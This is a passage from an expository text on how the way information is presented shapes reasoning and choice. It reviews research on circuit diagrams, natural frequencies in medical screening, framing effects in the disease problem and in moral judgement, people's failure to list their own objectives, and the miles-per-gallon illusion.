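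### Diagrams that readers have to learn

In these puzzles, almost anyone can see what is on top of what. Most technical diagrams need more explanation. Cheng (2002), in *Electrifying diagrams for learning*, invented one for electrical circuits, in which each component is a box. The height of the box is the voltage, its width is the current, its area is the power, and the slope of its diagonal is the resistance. Two resistors in series, of 1 and 2 ohms, connected to a 12-volt battery would look roughly like this:

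```
+----------------+
|     2 ohms     |
|   height 8 V   |
|                |
|   area 32 W    |
+----------------+
|     1 ohm      |
|   height 4 V   |
|   area 16 W    |
+----------------+
    width 4 A
```

Because the same current flows through both resistors, the boxes have the same width. The voltages must add up to 12, so together the boxes must fill the full height. Kirchhoff's laws, which describe how currents and voltages must balance in any circuit, become the rule that the boxes must form one rectangle without gaps or overlaps. A mistake in the equations may give a plausible but wrong number, while the same mistake in a scale drawing could leave a visible gap.

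Cheng taught one group to use these diagrams and another to use equations. The diagram group learned more, and did better on unfamiliar, complex problems and on questions whose answers had to satisfy several constraints at once. The two forms are equivalent at grade (a) with respect to the laws of circuits. But the experiment compared two ways of learning a subject, so the diagram group's advantage could come from better understanding gained during the lessons as well as from easier reading of a given problem.

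Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, criticise the general assumption that pictures are better than sentences, or animated and interactive graphics better than still ones. They argue that a graphic's value depends on the reader's experience with that kind of graphic, the subject and the task. Training matters even for numerals. Zhang and Norman point out that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, though the multiplication is the same, and Scaife and Rogers add that this kind of comparison holds for people used to decimal numbers.

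Text has advantages too. Ainsworth (2025), in *Multi-Representational Learning*, notes that sentences express abstractions and complicated negations better than pictures do. One can write "the knife is by the fork" without deciding how many prongs the fork has, which a drawing would require. For a rule such as "no customer may wait more than 40 minutes unless they agreed to it in advance", a sentence is probably clearer than any picture. Ainsworth suggests combining forms so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses, although researchers still ask how much a learner must already know to connect a text with a picture.

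### Percentages and counts

The most thoroughly studied statistical example is medical screening. Suppose 1% of women in a group have breast cancer. A test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Many people guess the answer is close to 80%. The problem can instead be described using 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is just under 8%.

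```
From percentages:  (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078
From counts:       8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078
```

These forms come close to grade (a). We can convert the percentages to counts by choosing a group of 1,000 and rounding 95.04 to 95, and convert the counts back by division. The only other difference is that a reader might mistake the 1,000 women for a real sample and therefore trust the figures more or less.

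The counts also make two harms easier to notice. The first is that 95 healthy women get a positive result, and some of them will presumably be frightened or have a biopsy they don't need. That is about 12 false alarms for every cancer the test finds. The second is that the test misses two cancers, which the reader can work out with one subtraction. With the percentages, she has to calculate how many women get false alarms, and 9.6% looks small beside 80%. She will see that the smaller rate applies to 99 times as many women only if she thinks to combine the figures.

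In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with counts. The researchers checked the students' written working as well as their answers, so lucky guesses didn't count. In a shorter version, which directly stated how many people tested positive and how many both tested positive and had the condition, the figures were 28% and 50%.

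*Meta-analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved problems that used percentages and about 24% solved problems that used counts, so most people still failed with counts. Visual aids and a shorter version of the problems also helped with both formats.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people evolved to learn about risks by keeping track of cases as they met them, so the mind handles counts more easily than percentages. They also pointed out that counts require less calculation. Supporters of the rival "nested sets" theory think counts help because they let the reader see how the groups fit inside each other, with the 8 women part of the 10 and the 10 part of the 1,000.

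Counts that refer to different groups can help separate these explanations. Suppose readers are told that 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, that 800 in 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 women without it test positive. These are whole numbers, but each refers to a different 1,000 women, so readers must still do nearly all the original calculation. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage did not expect such figures to help, and found that they didn't. Both sides accept that whole numbers alone are not enough to make the problem easier.

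Nested groups are harder to test without using counts. In *Solving Probabilistic and Statistical Problems*, Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) described a single person's chances, for instance that she has 10 chances in 1,000 of being ill and that 8 of these 10 go with a positive test. People did about as well as with counts of patients. Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation Facilitates Reasoning* that these "chances" are just counts under another name, so the dispute is now partly about the definition of a count. On either view, the percentages in the helpful version are already multiplied by the group sizes, and the reader has only one addition and one division left to do. This explanation fits Larkin and Simon's idea that a good form reduces the work of search, recognition and inference, and it doesn't require a special mental ability for counting.

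None of these scores measures how many people noticed that the false alarms were a harm. A reader can correctly work out 8 in 103 without wondering what happens to the other 95 women, or get the calculation wrong but immediately think that 95 sounds like a lot of frightened people. To find out what readers noticed, researchers would have to ask them whether the screening programme is worthwhile and what they considered in deciding.

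### When nobody can mark the answer

Puzzles and screening problems have correct answers, so researchers can use speed and errors to judge confidently which form is easier. But the experimenter tells people what to look for, so these experiments show how hard it is to find something when people are already looking for it. They don't show whether the same people would have looked without being asked, as the delivery manager would have to do with her log, or how much importance they would give to what they found.

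Studies of fairness come closer to testing value-relevant features, but their questions have no correct answer. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 online workers how fair it was for an algorithm to use particular facts about people in making predictions. Whether the information appeared as text or as a scatterplot significantly changed how fair the workers thought this was. The scenario and the participant's gender and education also affected the ratings.

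A scatterplot shows a point for each case, so a text is equivalent to it only if readers can recover every point from the text. A sentence that describes only the overall trend leaves out the exceptions, which may matter to someone judging fairness. The researchers also varied whether people saw the actual outcomes as well as the predictions. The versions with and without outcomes don't meet any grade of equivalence, because only the first lets people see whether the algorithm was right.

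Even if the displays were perfectly matched, a fairness rating would depend on both what people noticed and how much weight they gave it, and we have no correct rating to compare it with. A scatterplot might also make people trust the algorithm more simply because it looks more scientific than text.

*Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) tested whether bar charts of social groups' average outcomes encourage readers to blame a group's results on its members' failings. In four experiments, online workers saw either charts that hid the variation within each group, such as bars showing only the averages, or charts that emphasised it, such as plots with a dot for every person. They then rated how far they agreed with personal and external explanations of the gap between groups. They agreed more with personal explanations when the chart hid the variation.

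Suppose two groups have average salaries of £30,000 and £34,000, but salaries in both range from £18,000 to £60,000. A bar chart of the averages shows a clear gap and makes the groups look quite distinct. A dot plot of each person's salary shows the same gap, but also shows that many people in the lower-paid group earn more than many in the higher-paid one. The bar chart leaves out this overlap, just as the delivery firm's two mean waits left out the individual orders, so the two charts are not informationally equivalent.

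Holder and Xiong's result is still useful for choosing charts, because bars of averages are common and leaving out the variation evidently affects what readers think of the people in the data. But it doesn't establish that readers overlooked something in front of them. Researchers could test that by giving everyone the full list of salaries, along with either the bars or the dots. Both groups would then have the same facts about pay, so if the bars still led to more blame, the cause would have to be how the chart directed people's attention or what they took it to imply.

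## Experiments on framing, and the dispute over what they show

Researchers who study framing give people the same options in different words and compare their choices. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). One group of 152 students read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

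| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people saved | 600 saved (probability 1/3) or none saved (2/3) | 72% | 28% |
| Die | 400 people die | Nobody dies (probability 1/3) or 600 die (2/3) | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so the two sure options have the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. Yet the share of students choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when they read about deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

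Their explanation, prospect theory, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A reader of "200 saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts survivors as a gain, while a reader of "400 die" starts from no deaths and counts each death as a loss. Each further life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Without the theory's adjustment of probabilities, these formulas give the options the following values.

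```
             Sure option                  Gamble
Saved    200^0.88 ≈ 106               1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
Die      −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439      2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418
```

Most people choose the sure option in the first row and the gamble in the second. On this account, readers understand every number correctly, and the wording changes how much weight they give each outcome. If so, the disease problem is evidence about how people weigh outcomes, but offers very little about what they notice. Later experiments make this account less plausible.

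### How large the effect is

The framing effect itself is about as well established as any in psychology. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, from 1998, covered about 30,000 participants and a wide range of framing tasks, and found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. When he and Steiger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for unpublished results, the estimate rose to 0.52. In 2014, the Many Labs project, in which laboratories reran the disease problem and pooled all their results regardless of outcome, found an effect of 0.60. Im and Chen found an effect of almost the same size in 2022 with more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

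An effect of 0.60 means that roughly 36% of people choose an option under one framing and 64% under the other. That 28-point gap is a little over half the gap in the original experiment. DeKay and colleagues found a similar average gap, about 26 points, in 2022 when they varied the subject, the stakes, the probabilities and the page layout.

Other kinds of framing have weaker support. In attribute framing, people judge a single thing described by its good or bad side, such as beef that is "85% lean" or "15% fat". Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis of these effects, which covered 25 studies of food. The positive wording considerably improved people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but made almost no difference to what they intended to do (0.05). Health messages that stress the benefits of acting have nearly the same effect as those that stress the drawbacks of not acting, with a difference of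 around 0.10 or less.

### What the options leave unsaid

Each of the original sure options describes what happens to only some of the 600 people. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who won't be, whereas the gamble accounts for all 600 whichever way it turns out. A reader can easily get the missing number by subtracting 200 from 600, but, as with the delivery manager's averages, the calculation only helps someone who thinks of doing it.

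Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991 that such omissions cause the effect. According to their fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the options to a simple gist. "200 saved" becomes "some people live", and the gamble becomes "some people live or nobody does". Some survivors are better than none, so people choose the sure option. When the options are described in terms of deaths, people compare "some die" with "some die or nobody does", so they favour the gamble. In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna explains that zero differs in kind from any other amount because it marks the absence of something.

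This theory predicts that the framing effect will disappear if the description of the gamble leaves out its zero outcome, and grow if the description mentions only that outcome. Kühberger and Tanner tested these versions in 2010, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues confirmed their main findings in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021).

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. The experiment repeats one from DeKay and Dou's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, with a sample closer to the American adult population. Each of 1,697 people made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each option's description mentioned only its good side, only its bad side or both, which gives nine combinations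 for each wording. The table lists some of the results, labelled with the numbers from the original disease problem.

| What the descriptions mention | Chose gamble, "saved" wording | Chose gamble, "die" wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Gamble without its zero outcome, standard sure option | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
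| Gamble with only its zero outcome, standard sure option | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Sure option as "400 not saved" or "200 do not die", full gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |

In the fourth row, readers of the "saved" wording compared 200 people saved with a 2/3 chance that nobody would be, while readers of the "die" wording compared 400 deaths with a 1/3 chance of no deaths. The usual effect tripled in this row and reversed in the last one.

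Omissions also affect choices when the wording stays the same. Among people who read only about saving, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%, a difference of about 51 points and more than twice the standard framing effect. The share was highest among those who compared "400 not saved" with a 1/3 chance of saving 600. Prospect theory has no rule for how readers interpret phrases like "400 people will not be saved", or an option with half its description missing.

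When the descriptions mention both sides of both options, each wording follows from the other by arithmetic, so the versions meet grade (a). The standard sure options also meet it, provided that "200" means exactly 200. The shortened gambles are less strictly equivalent, because "a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens the other two times out of three, and a reader could imagine that some people survive then too. Part of the 71-point difference may therefore come from people making different assumptions about the unstated outcome.

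The second row is the most informative about noticing. Stating both sides removed more than half of the standard effect, as we would expect if many readers of the short version never work out the other number. But a reader might have worked out the 400 deaths and given them less weight because the short version didn't mention them, and choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The remaining 10 points probably reflect how readers weighed the numbers, since they had all of them on the page. Earlier researchers had reported that full descriptions eliminate the effect, but they usually tested fewer than 100 people on them, while DeKay tested 477.

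DeKay's preferred explanation for the remaining effect is that a sure "400 will not be saved" sounds milder than the gamble's "no people will be saved". He scores a description from +1, for mentioning only good things, to −1, for mentioning only bad ones. The data fit best if "400 not saved" scores about −0.2 instead of −1. A complete description of the sure option is then slightly positive when worded in terms of saving and slightly negative when worded in terms of dying. He estimated this adjustment from his new data, but it also accounted for the remaining effect in the two earlier samples.

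### "At least 200"

David Mandel has a more basic objection: most readers never thought the two sure options were the same. Someone who says she has £20 on her may well have £25. If the numbers in the sure options likewise mean "at least", then "200 people will be saved" means that between 200 and 600 people live, and "400 people will die" means that between 0 and 200 live. It would then be sensible to choose the first and reject the second.

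Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes an experiment he published the year before to test this. People chose between programmes for 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. With the standard wording, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who had read it as "at least" showed a framing effect. When the description also gave the number for the rest of the 600, the share who read it as "at least" fell to 24%, the share who read it as "exactly" rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared.

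Explaining the numbers can also change how people interpret them. When Mandel told people there were only 200 doses of vaccine, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, while 64% took "400 die" to mean at least 400, which describes the same outcomes. Jou, Shanteau and Harris had already found in 1996 that people given this explanation showed no framing effect.

Mandel expected that adding the word "exactly" would eliminate the effect, but the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported on the blog Data Colada that the effect persisted in this test. McKenzie and colleagues add that the objection doesn't apply well to gambles for money, where framing effects also occur and few people would interpret a sure payment as a minimum.

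DeKay's full descriptions also count against Mandel's explanation. If at least 200 of 600 people are safe and at least 400 are not, the numbers must be exactly 200 and 400, so the "at least" reading makes no difference. Yet a 10-point effect remained. Mandel's own evidence is also open to doubt, because people explained how they had read the number only after choosing, and some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. The "at least" reading probably contributes to the standard effect, but it can't be the whole cause.

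### A case where people do miss something

The disease problem has no correct answer, so a reader's choice can't show that she overlooked something she cared about. A less famous problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper comes much closer to showing such an oversight. They asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then make both.

- First decision: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
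- Second decision: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

Most students, 73%, chose A and D. Only 3% chose B and C. But a student who adds up each pair gets this:

| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C leave her $10 better off whatever happens. When another 86 students saw the totals, all of them chose B and C. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which one participant in ten played for small amounts of real money, and 60% still chose the worse pair.

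These two forms are equivalent by arithmetic alone. The result is hard to explain by how the students weighed the options, because hardly anyone prefers $10 less at the same odds. The students evidently did not notice that one pair was better, even though they could see both decisions and the instructions encouraged them to consider the two together.

A similar failure seems to occur with games in stages. Tversky and Kahneman offered 85 people a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Anyone who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. Of the 85, 74% chose the sure $30. Since only a quarter of players get that far, the real choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When 81 other people saw it in that form, only 42% chose the $30. The first group apparently treated the $30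 as certain and ignored the stage that made it unlikely. The word "sure" in the second stage made a 25% chance look better than it was, though we can't say that either choice was wrong.

### Taxes on the childless, and other moral judgements

The economist Thomas Schelling used an example from tax law to show that moral judgements have the same problem. Many tax systems charge households with children less than households without. Schelling asked his students whether this allowance should be larger for rich parents than for poor ones, and they found the idea outrageous. He then pointed out that the law could instead treat households with children as the normal case and add a surcharge for households without. The students also rejected the idea that the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich.

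Some invented sums make the conflict plain.

| Household | Tax without children | Tax with children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Higher income | £30,000 | £29,000 | £1,000 |

The gap is an allowance if we start from the middle column and a surcharge if we start from the next one. This schedule satisfies the students when the gap is treated as an allowance, because rich parents get no more than poor ones. It doesn't satisfy them when the gap is treated as a surcharge, because a childless household paying £3,000 of tax pays the same extra £1,000 as one paying £30,000. If the government cuts the tax on higher-income parents to £27,000, the childless rich pay a surcharge of £3,000, three times what the childless poor pay, which sounds fairer. But rich parents then also receive three times the allowance of poor parents. No set of figures can satisfy both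 judgements, because the first requires the gap at the higher income to be no larger than the gap at the lower income, and the second requires it to be larger.

The students presumably believed throughout that the tax system should not favour the rich, and applied that principle to whichever amount the wording named. The word "allowance" makes it natural to compare what parents receive, while "surcharge" makes it natural to compare what childless people pay. Asking what each of the four households should pay in total avoids both words, but that question is harder to answer.

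Schelling's example is a classroom demonstration, but psychologists have also tested moral framing in experiments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, on whether positive or negative wording affects moral judgements. When each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was d = 0.50, not far below the effect in the disease problem. They found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

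Philosophers disagree about what these experiments show. Many rely on intuitions about cases, meaning judgements that seem right without further argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Framing moral intuitions* (2008), argues that framing effects undermine this practice, because wording cannot make an act right or wrong. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under another, at least one of her intuitions is mistaken, and she usually can't tell which by introspection. So she needs an independent reason to trust an intuition before she relies on it.

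Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that moral intuitions are not perfectly reliable but denies that the evidence shows them to be unreliable enough to cause trouble for moral philosophy. By the same conversion as before, the average effect of d = 0.50 is roughly the difference between 38% and 62% of people approving of an act. On those figures, as few as 24% of people would give a different verdict if they read the other wording. If the other 76% would give the same verdict, moral intuitions would still be useful evidence.

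But 24% is only the minimum. The true share could be much higher, because switches from approval to disapproval cancel out switches the other way in the averages. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral framing effects within subjects* had the same people judge both versions of cases, using four types of moral framing effect. It concluded that the results strengthen the case against reliability.

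Rewording a case can also change a person's confidence in a verdict without changing the verdict, which is a further difficulty for the defence. When two intuitions conflict, philosophers often rely on their relative strength, so a wording that made one seem obvious and the other merely plausible could settle an argument without changing anyone's verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also faces an objection, because a change of verdict shows a mistake only if the two descriptions gave readers the same morally relevant information. The "at least" dispute shows how hard that can be to establish, even for a single number.

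### Should choices depend on the description?

Tversky and Kahneman compared changing frames to viewing a mountain range from different places. If one peak looks higher from one place and another looks higher from elsewhere, at least one impression must be wrong, even if we can't check the heights. Similarly, a preference that reverses when only the wording changes can't be right both times. Their standard for rational choice therefore required preferences to stay the same across equivalent descriptions, a principle called description invariance. They were more cautious about calling people irrational, and accepted that acting on the most readily available frame can be justified by the effort it saves.

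They also believed that people accept the principle themselves. In 1984 they wrote that respondents who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled, and want both to keep their answers and to be consistent. They published no data on this, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. Deborah Frisch published some in 1993. Among people who had shown the effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that they should have treated the two versions alike.

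McKenzie and colleagues then gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Participants chose the sure option 71% of the time with the "saved" wording and 55% of the time with the "die" wording, and about one person in five switched. Participants then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others. Arguments for and against invariance barely changed these ratings. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question, and Nielsen and Rehbeck got quite different results with another method in 2022. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that people who show the effect regard it as a mistake.

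The pairs of gambles make the strongest case for the invariance principle, because the students ended up with less money and got nothing in return. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this combination of choices is an error, but they doubt that many real decisions have this structure.

#### What a speaker's wording gives away

As with the "half empty" measuring cup, a listener can learn something extra from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this with real cups in 2006. The experimenter gave each person a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. After the pouring, both cups held the same amount, but people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

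Speakers also reveal their opinions through the descriptions they choose. In an older study, people playing the part of research managers gave a team a larger budget when its record was described as 30 successes in 50 projects than when it was described as 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie reversed the task, giving people either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asking them to describe its record to a manager. Those with the impressive team were more likely to mention successes. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly.

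This shows that wording carries information, but a framing effect could still have another cause. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested the link between that information and framing effects by describing a basketball player as having either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60%".

1. One group rated the player's value, and rated him higher if they had read "made".
2. A second group estimated how a typical player performs. Those who had read "made" gave lower estimates, so the player looked better by comparison.
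3. A third group saw both percentages for the player, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated him higher if the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

The third group never saw a one-sided description, so the inference about typical players was enough to reproduce the effect. In a second experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess what was typical. But the same people were as susceptible as anyone else to a one-sided description of a medical treatment.

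This account is persuasive for attribute framing. A reader who responds to "made 40%" may have picked up extra information from the choice of words, which one could test by telling her the league average and seeing whether the effect shrinks. The account works less well for the disease problem, where both programmes are described in the same wording, so the speaker's choice of wording would have to hint that one programme is better. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has shown that it does.

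#### Different descriptions, different reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that people can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even when they know it is the same thing. In his example from Greek tragedy, which Kühberger discusses, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the act as obeying Artemis or as murdering his child. Both descriptions are true, and each gives him a real reason that the other leaves out. Bermúdez thinks a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to take up each view in turn and compare them.

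Kühberger doubts that this extends to strictly equivalent wordings. Hearing that a project has a 30% chance of failure instead of a 70% chance of success does not seem to give someone a new reason. McKenzie and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they note that the theory of rational choice under such conflicts is far from settled and that Bermúdez himself does not explain simple risky-choice effects this way.

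They prefer a more modest idea, that people's values often don't rank every pair of options. Suppose a shopper thinks one point of comfort in a chair is worth somewhere between two and three points of style. She will prefer a chair with 5 for comfort and 5 for style to one with 4 and 6, because one extra point of style can't make up for the lost comfort. But if the second chair scores 4 and 7.5, her values don't rank the two. A small improvement to either chair wouldn't change that, which shows that she isn't simply indifferent.

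The disease problem may be similar. Someone who values the two programmes exactly equally should choose the sure one if it saves 201 people instead of 200. Many people would probably still feel torn, because guaranteeing some survivors and giving everyone a chance both seem valuable. If so, they are not making a mistake when the wording sways their choice.

Schelling's students are harder to excuse on these grounds because, although a person can reasonably be unsure how much more a childless household should pay, no single tax law can include both of their verdicts. Agamemnon knows both descriptions of what he is about to do, whereas most participants in framing experiments see only one description of their choice. We therefore can't tell whether they would stand by their choices after considering the other.

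## Experiments on which of their own aims people notice when choosing

In framing experiments, researchers usually tell people what is at stake, such as lives or money. In everyday decisions, people have to work out for themselves what they want, and they can forget some of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out when they write down their objectives, the things they hope to achieve by a decision.

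### Aims missing from people's own lists

In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing a business school again and listed every objective relevant to them. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 possible ones, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The other ticked objectives were ones they recognised as their own but had not thought of.

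A second study repeated this with executive MBA students, who ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. The third study used students who were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives before sending in a list, and got a reminder halfway through.

| Decision | Students analysed | Objectives ticked | On student's own list | Only recognised |
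|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, students had missed more than half of the objectives they ticked, including many that were important to them. In the second study, 35% of students had failed to list the objective they later ranked first, compared with 10% in the first study. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, not far below the 7.4 they gave the ones they had listed.

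A long list of attractive objectives encourages people to tick many of them, since few students would deny wanting an enjoyable internship. As a check, Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. Its average rating was only 2.9, so students weren't rating everything highly. A more serious limitation is that people may leave an aim off a list and still remember it when they choose. Someone who forgets to write down "short commute" may think of it when she sees the office address. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these omissions make decisions worse.

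A similar pattern appeared when Keeney interviewed 12 executives in the 1990s about the aims of Seagate Software, which the disk-drive manufacturer Seagate had built by buying about a dozen firms. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that the combined list represented the company's aims. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them.

### Prompts that help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people overlook some of their own objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list of objectives, and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had focused on too few aspects of the decision, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

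The researchers also sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories, and found that each student's own list was concentrated in some of them. In one study, the category a student had covered best contained 2.6 of her own objectives on average, compared with 1.8 if they had been spread evenly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers identified each student's best-covered category after seeing her list, so it would have been above average even if she had thought of objectives at random.

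In one of their experiments with prompts, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Those given headings to fill in, such as "personal costs", listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. But both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. Students who saw four examples before writing their lists did worse, later recognising 10.8 they had missed, perhaps because the examples kept them thinking about similar things.

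A second attempt worked better, as long as students had a reason to make an effort. In another experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more.

| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Research shows that people usually miss over half; add any more | 2.77 |
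| The same, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The same research, but add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same research, but add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same research, but add at least nine | 4.87 |

Students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, so they do not seem to have been padding their lists. The contrast between the first two rows suggests that most students who were only asked to review their lists thought they had finished. The delivery manager likewise had no reason to look at her log again, because she believed she had already seen everything that mattered.

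These experiments show that people have aims they don't think of unprompted. But the experiments don't compare equivalent forms of a problem, because the master list contains ideas that a blank page doesn't. Experiments on units of measurement come closer to that comparison, because they change how a fact is presented without changing the options.

### Miles per gallon

American drivers usually measure fuel economy in miles per gallon. Suppose one family replaces a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20, and their neighbours replace a car that does 25 with one that does 50. Over 100 miles, the first family saves more fuel, even though the neighbours' improvement sounds much larger.

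```
10 to 20 miles per gallon:   100/10 − 100/20 = 10 − 5 = 5 gallons saved
25 to 50 miles per gallon:   100/25 − 100/50 =  4 − 2 = 2 gallons saved
```

The fuel a car uses is the distance divided by its miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel the more efficient the car already is. Anyone can convert miles per gallon to gallons per 100 miles with one division, which makes the two measures a grade (a) pair.

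Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in 2008 that people rarely divide distance by miles per gallon to work out how much fuel a car uses. They asked 77 students to rank five changes of car by how much fuel each would save someone driving 10,000 miles a year. Sixty per cent ranked them by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved. On average, students ranked a change from 34 to 50 miles per gallon first and a change from 16 to 20 fourth, although the change from 16 to 20 saves more fuel (125 gallons a year, compared with 94). When Larrick and Soll asked 74 other people what they would pay for more efficient engines, the offers also rose in a straight line with miles per gallon. People therefore undervalued modest improvements on a car that did 15 miles per gallon and offered too much for an engine that did 55.

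Their third experiment tested whether also showing gallons per 100 miles would help people choose the plan that saves more fuel. In the problem, a town has 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon and 100 that get 34, and each car is driven 10,000 miles a year. The town can replace the first group with cars that get 19, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or the second with cars that get 44, saving 6,684. Only 25% of people who saw miles per gallon alone chose the plan that saved more fuel, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

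The instructions told these people that reducing fuel consumption was the overriding goal, so they had not forgotten that aim, but they failed to notice which plan achieved it. As with Tversky and Kahneman's pairs of gambles, one answer was plainly better by their own standard, so differences in how people weigh their aims can't easily explain the result. American fuel economy labels now also give consumption per mile, though less prominently, as Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* notes.

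### Greenhouse ratings and fuel costs

The unit used to describe an option can also affect whether people think of an aim. Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017), in *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, tested this with choices between cars. They call a translated attribute a "signpost" when it reminds people of something they care about and points them to the option that serves it.

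Participants had to assume that they would drive 15,000 miles a year for five years and that fuel cost $3.70 a gallon. In every pair, the car with the lower price used more fuel. Here is one of the nine pairs, with totals that participants did not see.

| Car | Price | Annual fuel cost | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,799 | $2,775 | $39,674 |
| B | $29,999 | $2,220 | $41,099 |

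Car B burns 150 fewer gallons a year but costs $1,425 more over the five years. Someone who cares only about money should choose A, while someone who also cares about emissions might reasonably choose B. In five of the other pairs, the more efficient car was cheaper overall.

#### Do people's values affect their choices?

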